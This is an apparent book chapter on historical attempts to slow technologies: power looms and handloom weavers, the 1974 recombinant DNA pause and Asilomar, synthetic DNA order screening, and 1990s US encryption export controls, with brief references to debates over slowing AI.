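The new spinning machines at first made weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s, but only 300 hours on the latest mules by about 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). The yarn still had to be woven on handlooms, usually in weavers' cottages, and merchants competed for weavers. Allen estimates that from 1793 to 1817 handloom weavers earned 93 per cent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's.

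Allen argues that handloom weavers' prosperity led to the power loom. A good handloom weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute, nearly twice the speed of Horrocks's power loom. The machine could compete only because weavers had become so expensive, because factories ran longer hours and hired women at lower pay, and because a new device for preparing the yarn let one worker mind two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned their old relative wage, the power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to be profitable, a speed British looms did not reach until around 1820.

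His figures for Britain's cotton industry show how the change went:

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 250,000 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

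Handloom weavers' pay collapsed well before their jobs disappeared. In 1806 a weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice a factory worker's wage. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence, compared with 124 in the factory, and by 1830 only 75. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 23 in 1820 and 13½ in 1830, and had to pay for the looms out of that. Weavers told Parliament in 1835 that a week's earnings around 1800 had bought 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat. By the early 1820s, the amount of food a week's work could buy had fallen by more than 60 per cent, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

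Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom, but weavers' wages had already fallen by more than half from their 1806 level by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Between those years, another 56,000 people took up handloom weaving, which was cheap to start and easy to learn, and the new arrivals must have pushed down the rates that merchants paid. The power loom is a much better explanation for what happened after 1820, when it kept wages from recovering and then eliminated the work. Holding back the power loom would have done little to help the weavers of 1815.

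Displaced handloom weavers had few alternatives. Factory weaving employed only 11,000 people in 1820 and 75,000 in 1833, and mill owners preferred women and children. Some weavers refused to work in the mills because they would have had an overseer and a fixed day, whereas at home they chose their own hours and worked among their families. Many worked more at their own looms. Weavers had reportedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they worked six days of 14 to 16 hours. They petitioned Parliament repeatedly, but fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law long barred workers from bargaining together. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, records one weaver's proposal to tax power looms at the same amount a handloom weaver paid.

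Power looms took about thirty years, from 1815 to 1845, to go from 5 to 95 per cent of the cloth, which is most of a working life. Retirements could have eased the displacement of handloom weavers over that time, but the trade kept recruiting. Suppose that weavers worked for 40 years and that their ages were evenly spread. If nobody had joined the trade after 1820, 6,000 would have retired each year, and the 240,000 weavers of that year would have shrunk to 174,000 by 1831. The statistician George Wood, whose series Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, still puts the number at 240,000 in 1831. On these assumptions, some 66,000 people entered the trade in eleven years, even as power looms were replacing it. Many were probably weavers' own children, for whom the family loom was the nearest work.

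### Polanyi on the rate of change

The economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) thought that governments had once known how to handle this kind of change and had forgotten. His example in *The Great Transformation* was the enclosures of Tudor England, when landlords fenced off open fields and common land and often turned ploughland into sheep pasture. He accepted that enclosure was an improvement, since enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land and the wool gave work to spinners and weavers. But pasture needed few hands, so landlords pulled down cottages and whole villages emptied. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown passed laws against this, and its courts and officials tried to enforce them.

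The laws against enclosure failed to stop it, and later historians called them futile. Polanyi replied that this was the wrong standard, because a law that fails to stop a change may still slow it down. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction," he wrote, and governments usually have more control over the rate. The harm depends on how fast people lose their livelihoods compared with how fast they can find new ones. A family with ten years to move into the wool trade may manage it, but the same family evicted in one winter ends up begging. This is the same comparison as the one between D and A, with new livelihoods in place of defences.

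Polanyi's evidence that the Crown slowed enclosure is thin. He concedes that the legislation did not seem to have stopped it, "nor even to have obstructed it seriously". Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across the pasture to pass it off as tilled land. Yet he later says that England avoided grave damage only because the Tudors and early Stuarts slowed the process. He may have meant that royal officials achieved what the statutes could not, and he also credits the Crown with helping the people who lost their homes. But his claim depends on how quickly enclosure would have gone without the Crown, which he does not estimate. Rogan (2013), in *Karl Polanyi at the Margins of English Socialism, 1934–1947*, finds that even socialist historians, who might have been his allies, rejected his account of how capitalism arose.

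The example is weak, but the general point still holds because it is nearly arithmetic. Fewer people are left without work when old jobs disappear more slowly than new ones appear.

### Whether slower looms would have helped

Acemoglu and Johnson explain why new work did not appear in time. A machine that takes over a task raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if something else increases the demand for labour. Weaving had expanded to absorb the spinners displaced by machines, but when weaving was mechanised too, no other stage of production needed the weavers. Railways began to create new kinds of jobs in the 1830s, but these became common only after about 1850. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this in 1821, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles probably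 helped to change his mind.

On that account, if the power loom had spread twenty years later, displaced weavers would have faced a better labour market, which supports Polanyi. Acemoglu and Johnson do not draw that conclusion. They emphasise what kind of machines people build and who has the power to claim a share of the gains, and they credit the later improvement partly to wider voting rights and legal trade unions. Without those changes, a delay might only have prolonged the weavers' poverty.

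Historians have long doubted that slowing economic change is worth its price. Arthur Innes, one of those whom Polanyi was answering, wrote that Tudor attempts to preserve employment forced industry into unsuited fields and capital into poorer investments. For the nineteenth century the case rests on what the machines did for everybody else. Gregory Clark estimates that average real wages in Britain rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851. If so, a long delay would have taken a good deal from millions of workers to spare a few hundred thousand. Allen's own estimate for the same years is 25 per cent, and Acemoglu and Johnson prefer it because they find his price index more reliable. Neither figure shows how much of the rise came from power looms, and clothing was a small part of what a working family spent. (Economists now build formal models of this trade-off.)

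Some places mechanised late, and their workers did not prosper. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London and of the eastern counties were so hostile to machinery that nobody tried to introduce it there, and Manchester and Macclesfield undersold them completely. Linen weavers in Ulster kept their handlooms into the 1850s, mainly because they were so poor. Allen quotes a writer of 1862 who explained that no power loom could work much more cheaply than a man on a shilling a day. Mill owners brought in power looms after famine and emigration made labour scarce.

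Spitalfields also shows why the export bans mattered to the weavers at home. A country can slow its own use of machines without much economic loss only while no other country has them. By 1814 Massachusetts had a working power loom, and cotton goods made up two-fifths of British exports. If Britain had seriously restricted power weaving in Lancashire, it would have lost part of that trade to foreign producers within a decade or two, and the handloom weavers would have lost the work anyway.

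Parliament could have helped the handloom weavers without restricting power looms. In 1820, raising the wages of all 240,000 from 99 pence a week to the factory wage of 124 would have cost about £1.3 million a year, or roughly 7 per cent of Britain's annual cotton export earnings a few years earlier. A plain wage subsidy would have drawn more people into weaving, so the money would have had to be limited to existing weavers or used to help them and their children into other trades. Parliament held inquiries instead. The main proposal was to help weavers leave the trade, which *The Industrial Revolution* describes as a matter more for individuals and charities than for the government.

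## Genetic engineering: a research pause in 1974 and the later spread of DNA synthesis

The molecular biologists who wanted to pause some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 had an easier task than Parliament had in trying to contain spinning machines. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the people asking for the pause ran those laboratories. Half a century later, the field relies on DNA that hundreds of companies sell by mail order, and governments are still working out how to control the sales.

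Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was one of the first to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Before he published his technique, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague named Robert Pollack worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out, so he put off further experiments. By the summer of 1973, however, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president asked Berg for help.

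### Why the pause held

Berg's committee of eleven scientists, which included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published its request on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only that researchers carefully weigh experiments with other animal DNA. It also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, and it admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

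Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the description can only mean that no breach came to light.

Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares the 1974 appeal with one in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. That attempt failed within months because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Joliot had been asked by others to stop, whereas several of the scientists best able to break the 1974 pause had signed the appeal for it.

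The terms also made the pause easy to follow. Laboratories could continue most of their work, their rivals had also stopped the restricted experiments, and everyone expected to reconsider the pause at a meeting within months. No company had a product to protect. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States, could withhold money from anyone who ignored its advice. A longer or broader pause would have required much more restraint from scientists.

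### Asilomar and graded containment

About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high risk, and matched types of experiment to them. It called for protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. Some experiments had to wait, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

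The NIH guidelines of July 1976 turned these principles into two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die if they escaped. At the lowest level, researchers could use the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which was unlikely to settle in the human bowel. The next level required a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The highest level added safety tests on animals.

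The weakened strains, the main new defence, were not ready when the pause ended. People at Asilomar expected them soon, but the microbiologist Roy Curtiss took until 1976 to produce one that the NIH would certify. In the terms used earlier, A was longer than D. The participants dealt with this by tying permission to containment, so that riskier experiments had to wait for a suitable strain while the others went ahead. Laboratories that wanted to do the riskier work therefore had a reason to help develop the safer bacteria.

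The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, so it is hard to say what the pause achieved. If recombinant bacteria were never going to cause an epidemic, the containment prevented little, though nobody could have known that in 1974. The pause also did little to slow research. Most of the deferred work lost about seven months, plus some further time while laboratories met the new requirements, and American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. The National Library of Medicine credits the common rules with helping research proceed safely afterwards and calming the public. Berg was less sure for a time. In March 1977 he told a television interviewer that the pause had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again, according to Distillations, the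 magazine of the Science History Institute.

### Scientists as their own regulators

Asilomar has become the usual precedent for proposals to pause research, including AI research, but critics have long objected to how it worked. Researchers in the field organised the meeting with money from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, which also funded much of their research. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the participants "an elite group". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it.

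The agenda was also narrow. The summary statement deals with accidental harm to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants. It does not discuss deliberate misuse or the genetic alteration of humans. Leaving these subjects out probably helped the participants agree in four days. Most of them had no special knowledge of weapons or ethics, but they did not refer the omitted questions to anyone else.

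In the 1970s, federal, state and local legislators proposed controls of their own. No national law passed, but the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976. A panel of residents studied the question and let the work resume with extra conditions. Their decision was close to what the scientists had wanted, which weakens the argument that ordinary citizens would have shut the field down.

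Self-regulation also became harder to maintain once the work had commercial value. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Companies without NIH funding did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would.

### From a few laboratories to mail order

In 1974 biologists could cut and join DNA taken from living things, but they could not make long stretches of it from scratch. Today a customer can type a sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. The price of a synthetic gene fell from roughly $10 per letter of genetic code around 2000 to less than 10 cents by the late 2010s. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, put the number of known suppliers at more than 700 and the market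 at about $6 billion a year. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site, so they no longer need a supplier for every order.

Policymakers noticed the risks of DNA synthesis in stages. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that the result did not surprise virologists, who had known the principle for two decades. The result changed the policy debate because governments had until then relied on guarding stocks of dangerous viruses. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA in the name of an invented company, and the supplier sent it to a house in London.

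The third event was the recreation of horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox that is not known to threaten people. In 2017 news broke that a Canadian team led by David Evans, which wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, had made the virus from commercially supplied DNA. Critics doubted that the benefit justified the work or its publication, while Evans argued that the work only confirmed what was already possible. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold live smallpox virus. Whichever side was right, after 2017 guarding those stocks looked like a weaker guarantee against the return of smallpox.

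Despite these changes, a pathogen is still harder to acquire than a book. Epstein and colleagues cite biosecurity specialists who point out that obtaining short pieces of DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and that there are other routes to a pathogen. The DNA has spread much more widely than the skill needed to use it. It is disputed how much the need for skill still protects against misuse, and manufacturers may build more of that skill into machines, as they did with the polymerase chain reaction.

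### How suppliers screen orders

The sale of synthetic DNA is nevertheless a chokepoint, since it is where a sequence on a computer becomes a physical substance. Suppliers can use sequence screening, in which software compares an order with a database of DNA from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines any match. They can also use customer screening, in which they check who the buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the order.

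Companies began screening orders voluntarily. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American firm Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test screening software. Companies also acted out of fear of bad legislation. A 2004 American law against making smallpox virus defined it so broadly that it arguably covered the smallpox vaccine too, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders under a common protocol.

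Falling prices made the checks harder to afford. Suppose a customer orders a gene 1,500 letters long and a specialist's review costs the supplier $30. If the price drops from $1 to 8 cents a letter, the gene's price falls from $1,500 to $120, and the review's share of that price rises from 2 per cent to 25 per cent. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers tried to remove the human reviewer, but they withdrew the plan within months after critics called it less effective than what many firms already did. A supplier that doesn't screen can still charge less and deliver sooner.

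According to Zakaria and colleagues, only 69 of the 700 or more known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. This probably understates the share of the world's DNA that is screened, because some suppliers may screen without saying so and the consortium includes many of the biggest, among them BGI in China. More worryingly, when a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered material that should have aroused suspicion, 36 of the 38 suppliers tested shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. The number of companies that screen is therefore a poor measure of protection. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set separate goals for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

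Screening against a list can also miss sequences that aren't on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. They worked entirely on computers and gave the corresponding DNA sequences to four screening programs, which missed many of them. The researchers reported this confidentially to the software's makers, and after an update the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

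Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful. The researchers did use delay on a small scale, holding back publication until most of the software had a fix, and they still restrict access to the most sensitive data. The fix was only partial, and Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated programs performed unevenly in later tests.

### The rules in late 2026

Governments have approached screening in different ways.

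| | Main instrument | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue |

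The United States issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010 and a funding requirement in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that requirement within 90 days, and the replacement came 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main changes. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Before this policy, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes.

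The policy binds only people who take federal money, the same weakness as in 1976. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also leaves out benchtop machines that laboratories already own, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy. She adds that manufacturers may offer to buy the old machines back but do not have to. NIST may also lack the money for its new duties.

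Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, are more hopeful about how far American rules can reach. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases, and foreign suppliers who want their business would have to screen, so rules for the whole American market might affect about half of global orders. The November policy will affect fewer because it does not cover the whole market, but two bills in Congress could. Large American suppliers support such legislation, partly because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't. Their support is an advantage that Parliament lacked with its export ban, which many machine makers opposed.

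Gronvall regards screening as one tool among many and wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic. That is probably the right priority if screening remains incomplete. In the nine years since the horsepox news, governments have made only a modest start on controlling the sale of DNA. The covid pandemic did far more than screening policy to speed up vaccine development.

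### Restraint without a chokepoint

Biologists have also left some things undone even though they had the materials. No one has produced a confirmed human clone since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but the procedure is also so unreliable that few parents would accept it even if it were legal. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, their more successful experiment produced two surviving animals from 79 transferred embryos.

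Editing the genes of embryos is a harder test of restraint, because it could appeal to parents with inherited diseases. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in Nature for a moratorium on clinical use, perhaps for five years. The norm against editing embryos did not stop He, but it discouraged others from following his example. The norm may not last, as at least two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said in 2025 that they were researching embryo editing to establish whether it could be safe.

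Researchers have acted earliest on mirror life. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that its natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and they asked researchers not to try and funders not to fund attempts. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

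This is probably as close as a controller will come to escaping Collingridge's dilemma. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and biologists can foresee much of the danger from what they already know about immunity, though the argument remains untested. But unlike the 1974 pause, the proposed restraint has no obvious end, and it has to last if no defence is feasible. The 38 scientists did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs. Progress on these molecules could gradually make a whole mirror organism easier to build.

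Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, uses cases like these to argue that people don't inevitably build every valuable technology. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering, nuclear power and several kinds of medical research as work that societies have slowed or left alone despite its apparent value. One example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, after some children in an early trial developed rheumatic fever.

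Her examples refute the claim that every useful technology spreads quickly, but they are weaker evidence that deliberate restraint works. Nuclear power spread to about thirty countries, and some countries that rejected it buy electricity from neighbours that use it. A strep A vaccine would undoubtedly be valuable, but manufacturers still had none on the market nearly twenty years after the ban ended, so scientific difficulty and poor commercial prospects must explain part of the delay.

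The list also has the opposite bias from Suleyman's, because Grace looked for technologies that had not spread, so neither list can show how often restraint succeeds. A fair count would include every technology that somebody seriously tried to hold back, chosen before anyone knew the outcome. But some of its successes would still be provisional, as embryo editing shows, and it would miss projects that cautious scientists dropped before publishing anything.

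## Strong encryption: export controls on software in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from foreigners. Unlike synthetic DNA, which suppliers still have to ship physically, the software was information that anyone with a modem could send abroad. The controls nevertheless lasted until January 2000, and for several years they kept strong encryption out of the programs that most people used.

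Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. Until the 1970s, both sides needed the same key and had to exchange it safely beforehand. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement the American programmer wrote for a court case, describes government couriers carrying keys in satchels handcuffed to their wrists, a service ordinary people did not have.

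Public-key encryption, which American researchers published in 1976 and 1977, made the couriers unnecessary. Each user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

In RSA, the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key is 33 together with a second number, here 3. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the power of 3, divides the result (64) by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient's private key is 7. Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to discover that 33 is 3 × 11 to work out the private key. That is easy for 33, but in the 1990s nobody could do it for the product of two primes with 300 digits each. Because RSA is slow,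 programs mainly use it to agree on an ordinary shared key, which then encrypts the rest of the conversation.

### Why encryption counted as a munition

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, dominated American cryptography, and the main users of advanced ciphers were soldiers, diplomats and spies. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study, describes how the government kept encryption on its Munitions List, among items "inherently military in character". Exporters needed the State Department's permission, but Americans could use any encryption they liked at home.

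The government feared that encryption would make intelligence harder to gather. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a State Department official who argued that encryption could hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

At first the NSA also tried to slow the research. In the late 1970s one of its employees warned unofficially that a conference talk by Stanford researchers on public-key encryption might break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. From 1980 cryptographers could send their papers to the NSA for voluntary review, and the agency asked for only a few changes. By the 1990s the mathematics was public, and only the controls on products still had some effect.

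### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to ease exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The public keys that such programs used to exchange the shared key could have up to 512 bits. Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can factor the number they contain instead of trying every possible key. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length.

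Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The same computer would have needed much longer for other key lengths:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Position in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
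| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | Easy to export in mass-market software |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | The American standard since 1977; export usually needed a licence |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 700,000 years | Proposed for easier export in 1995, if someone else held a copy of the key |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | On sale in the United States in Netscape's boxed web browser |

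A 128-bit cipher therefore has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many keys as a 40-bit one. A billion computers like the student's, working together, would have needed nearly a million times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

The National Research Council could find no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Such a limit is useful to an intelligence agency only while the agency can break the keys and hardly anyone else can, and by 1996 a student could break 40-bit keys.

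### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that Phil Zimmermann read as a step towards compulsory "trap doors", which would let the government read anyone's encrypted messages. He responded by writing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that gave ordinary computer users public-key encryption for email. He released it for free that June, hoping it would spread before encryption became illegal.

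Someone posted PGP on Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups, and it soon turned up in London and Moscow, according to Reason's *Technology* (1994). The government treated posting encryption software online as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the export. His lawyer said that he had only given the program to friends and never intentionally exported it. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports that the prosecutor closed the case in January 1996 without giving a reason and warned that the law had not changed. By then PGP was, in Zimmermann's words, the de facto world standard for encrypting email, and Amnesty International was using it.

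Meanwhile MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a $55 book in a typeface that a scanner could read. In January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that the book was free of export controls. It got no reply and published in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the three agencies involved could not agree. In another case, the government had let a printed book of encryption code leave the country but decided that a floppy disk with essentially the same code was a defence article. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of PGP as a working program by scanning its printed code, without anyone having exported a disk.

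### Foreign products and the Clipper chip

A survey by the firm Trusted Information Systems, which critics of the controls often cited, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and was not impressed. One British program accepted keys of a single character, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The council had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average.

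American companies were much further ahead in general-purpose software with built-in encryption, such as browsers and operating systems. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no foreign product of this kind. American firms also made more than half of the world's information technology sales. Because a small number of American companies supplied the software that most people used, the government had a chokepoint even though encryption itself was everywhere.

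The Clinton administration tried to use its influence over such companies at home too. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that would have made wiretaps much harder. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt calls with a secret NSA cipher, and the government would hold a copy of each chip's key "in escrow", for use when it had legal authority to listen. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, but in February 1994 the government adopted it as a voluntary standard. AT&T put the chip in its telephone. Later that year Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that a user could defeat the escrow feature and still use the cipher. Few private customers bought Clipper telephones, and the government soon gave up on the chip.

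### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the code, his instructions in English, and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995.

Snuffle was partly meant to make a political point about the export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These common tools turn data into a short code from which nobody can recover the original. Snuffle described how to turn a hash function into an encryption system, so anyone with a hash function and a few pages of text could make something the rules controlled.

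On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The government argued that it was regulating what source code does when a computer runs it, and that this function distinguished code from blueprints or recipes. The majority replied that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint on speech, and that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion and no firm deadline.

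The ruling was famous but had limited legal effect. It did not address object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software, so it would not have freed Netscape to export its browser with strong encryption. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000. That month, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeal court held that the constitution protects source code as speech.

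### Why the controls ended

The White House announced the change in September 1999 and issued the new rules in January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a technical review, and programmers could post open-source code after notifying the government. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute the change to court rulings and executive action but do not explain why the executive acted. They use the episode to argue against strict controls on AI, where anyone can copy a downloadable model as easily as encryption software.

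Software was so easy to copy that the encryption method itself could not be kept in the United States. Yet export controls lasted more than eight years after the encryption program PGP was already abroad in 1991. According to the National Research Council, free encryption programs on the internet worried intelligence agencies less than one might expect. Few people used them because they came with little support and had to be installed and learned separately, and companies were unlikely to rely on them.

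Foreign supply mattered more because it threatened American companies, which made about half of their sales abroad. Like the British machine makers before them, they complained that the ban drove away customers and encouraged foreign competitors. They also found ways around it. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the American firm RSA Security ended up hiring developers abroad, because strong encryption was easier to import than to export. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free encryption library that later became OpenSSL, which many of the world's web servers use.

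Commercial demand was probably the strongest reason for the change. Banks were the main customers for encryption when the government exempted them from the key-length limits. Once people began to shop online, every retailer and customer also needed to protect payments. Free-speech law seems to have affected the timing of the change and the treatment of open-source code, since the government changed its rules while the Bernstein case awaited rehearing. The order of events is not enough to separate these causes cleanly, and cheaper computers also made the 40-bit limit harder to defend every year.

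### What the delay achieved

The controls caused almost no delay for anyone willing to install PGP, but they probably delayed strong encryption by about four years for people who used whatever came with their computer. Netscape had a browser with 128-bit encryption by early 1996 but could not export that version freely until 2000.

The delay affected Americans too, although no law limited what they could use. Netscape offered only its 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too, and sold the 128-bit version in a box. More Americans used the 40-bit version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. Supporting two versions was expensive, so some companies sold only the weak one.

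Supporters of the controls wanted to delay the spread of encryption, and never claimed that they could stop it for good. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would become less able to read foreign communications, but wanted this to happen more slowly. They pointed out that much of the traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted, and that few businesses abroad used encryption. In their view, each year of delay was worthwhile because agencies could keep reading those messages in the meantime.

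Critics replied that few Americans used encryption either, so lack of interest could explain its slow spread. The most important targets were also the hardest for the controls to affect, because major powers made their own ciphers and hostile states were unlikely to worry about pirating American software. The National Research Council accepted parts of both arguments, concluding that export controls had slowed the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge", and that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearance, and they judged that the secret evidence was not essential to the debate, but outsiders still cannot check how valuable the extra intelligence was.

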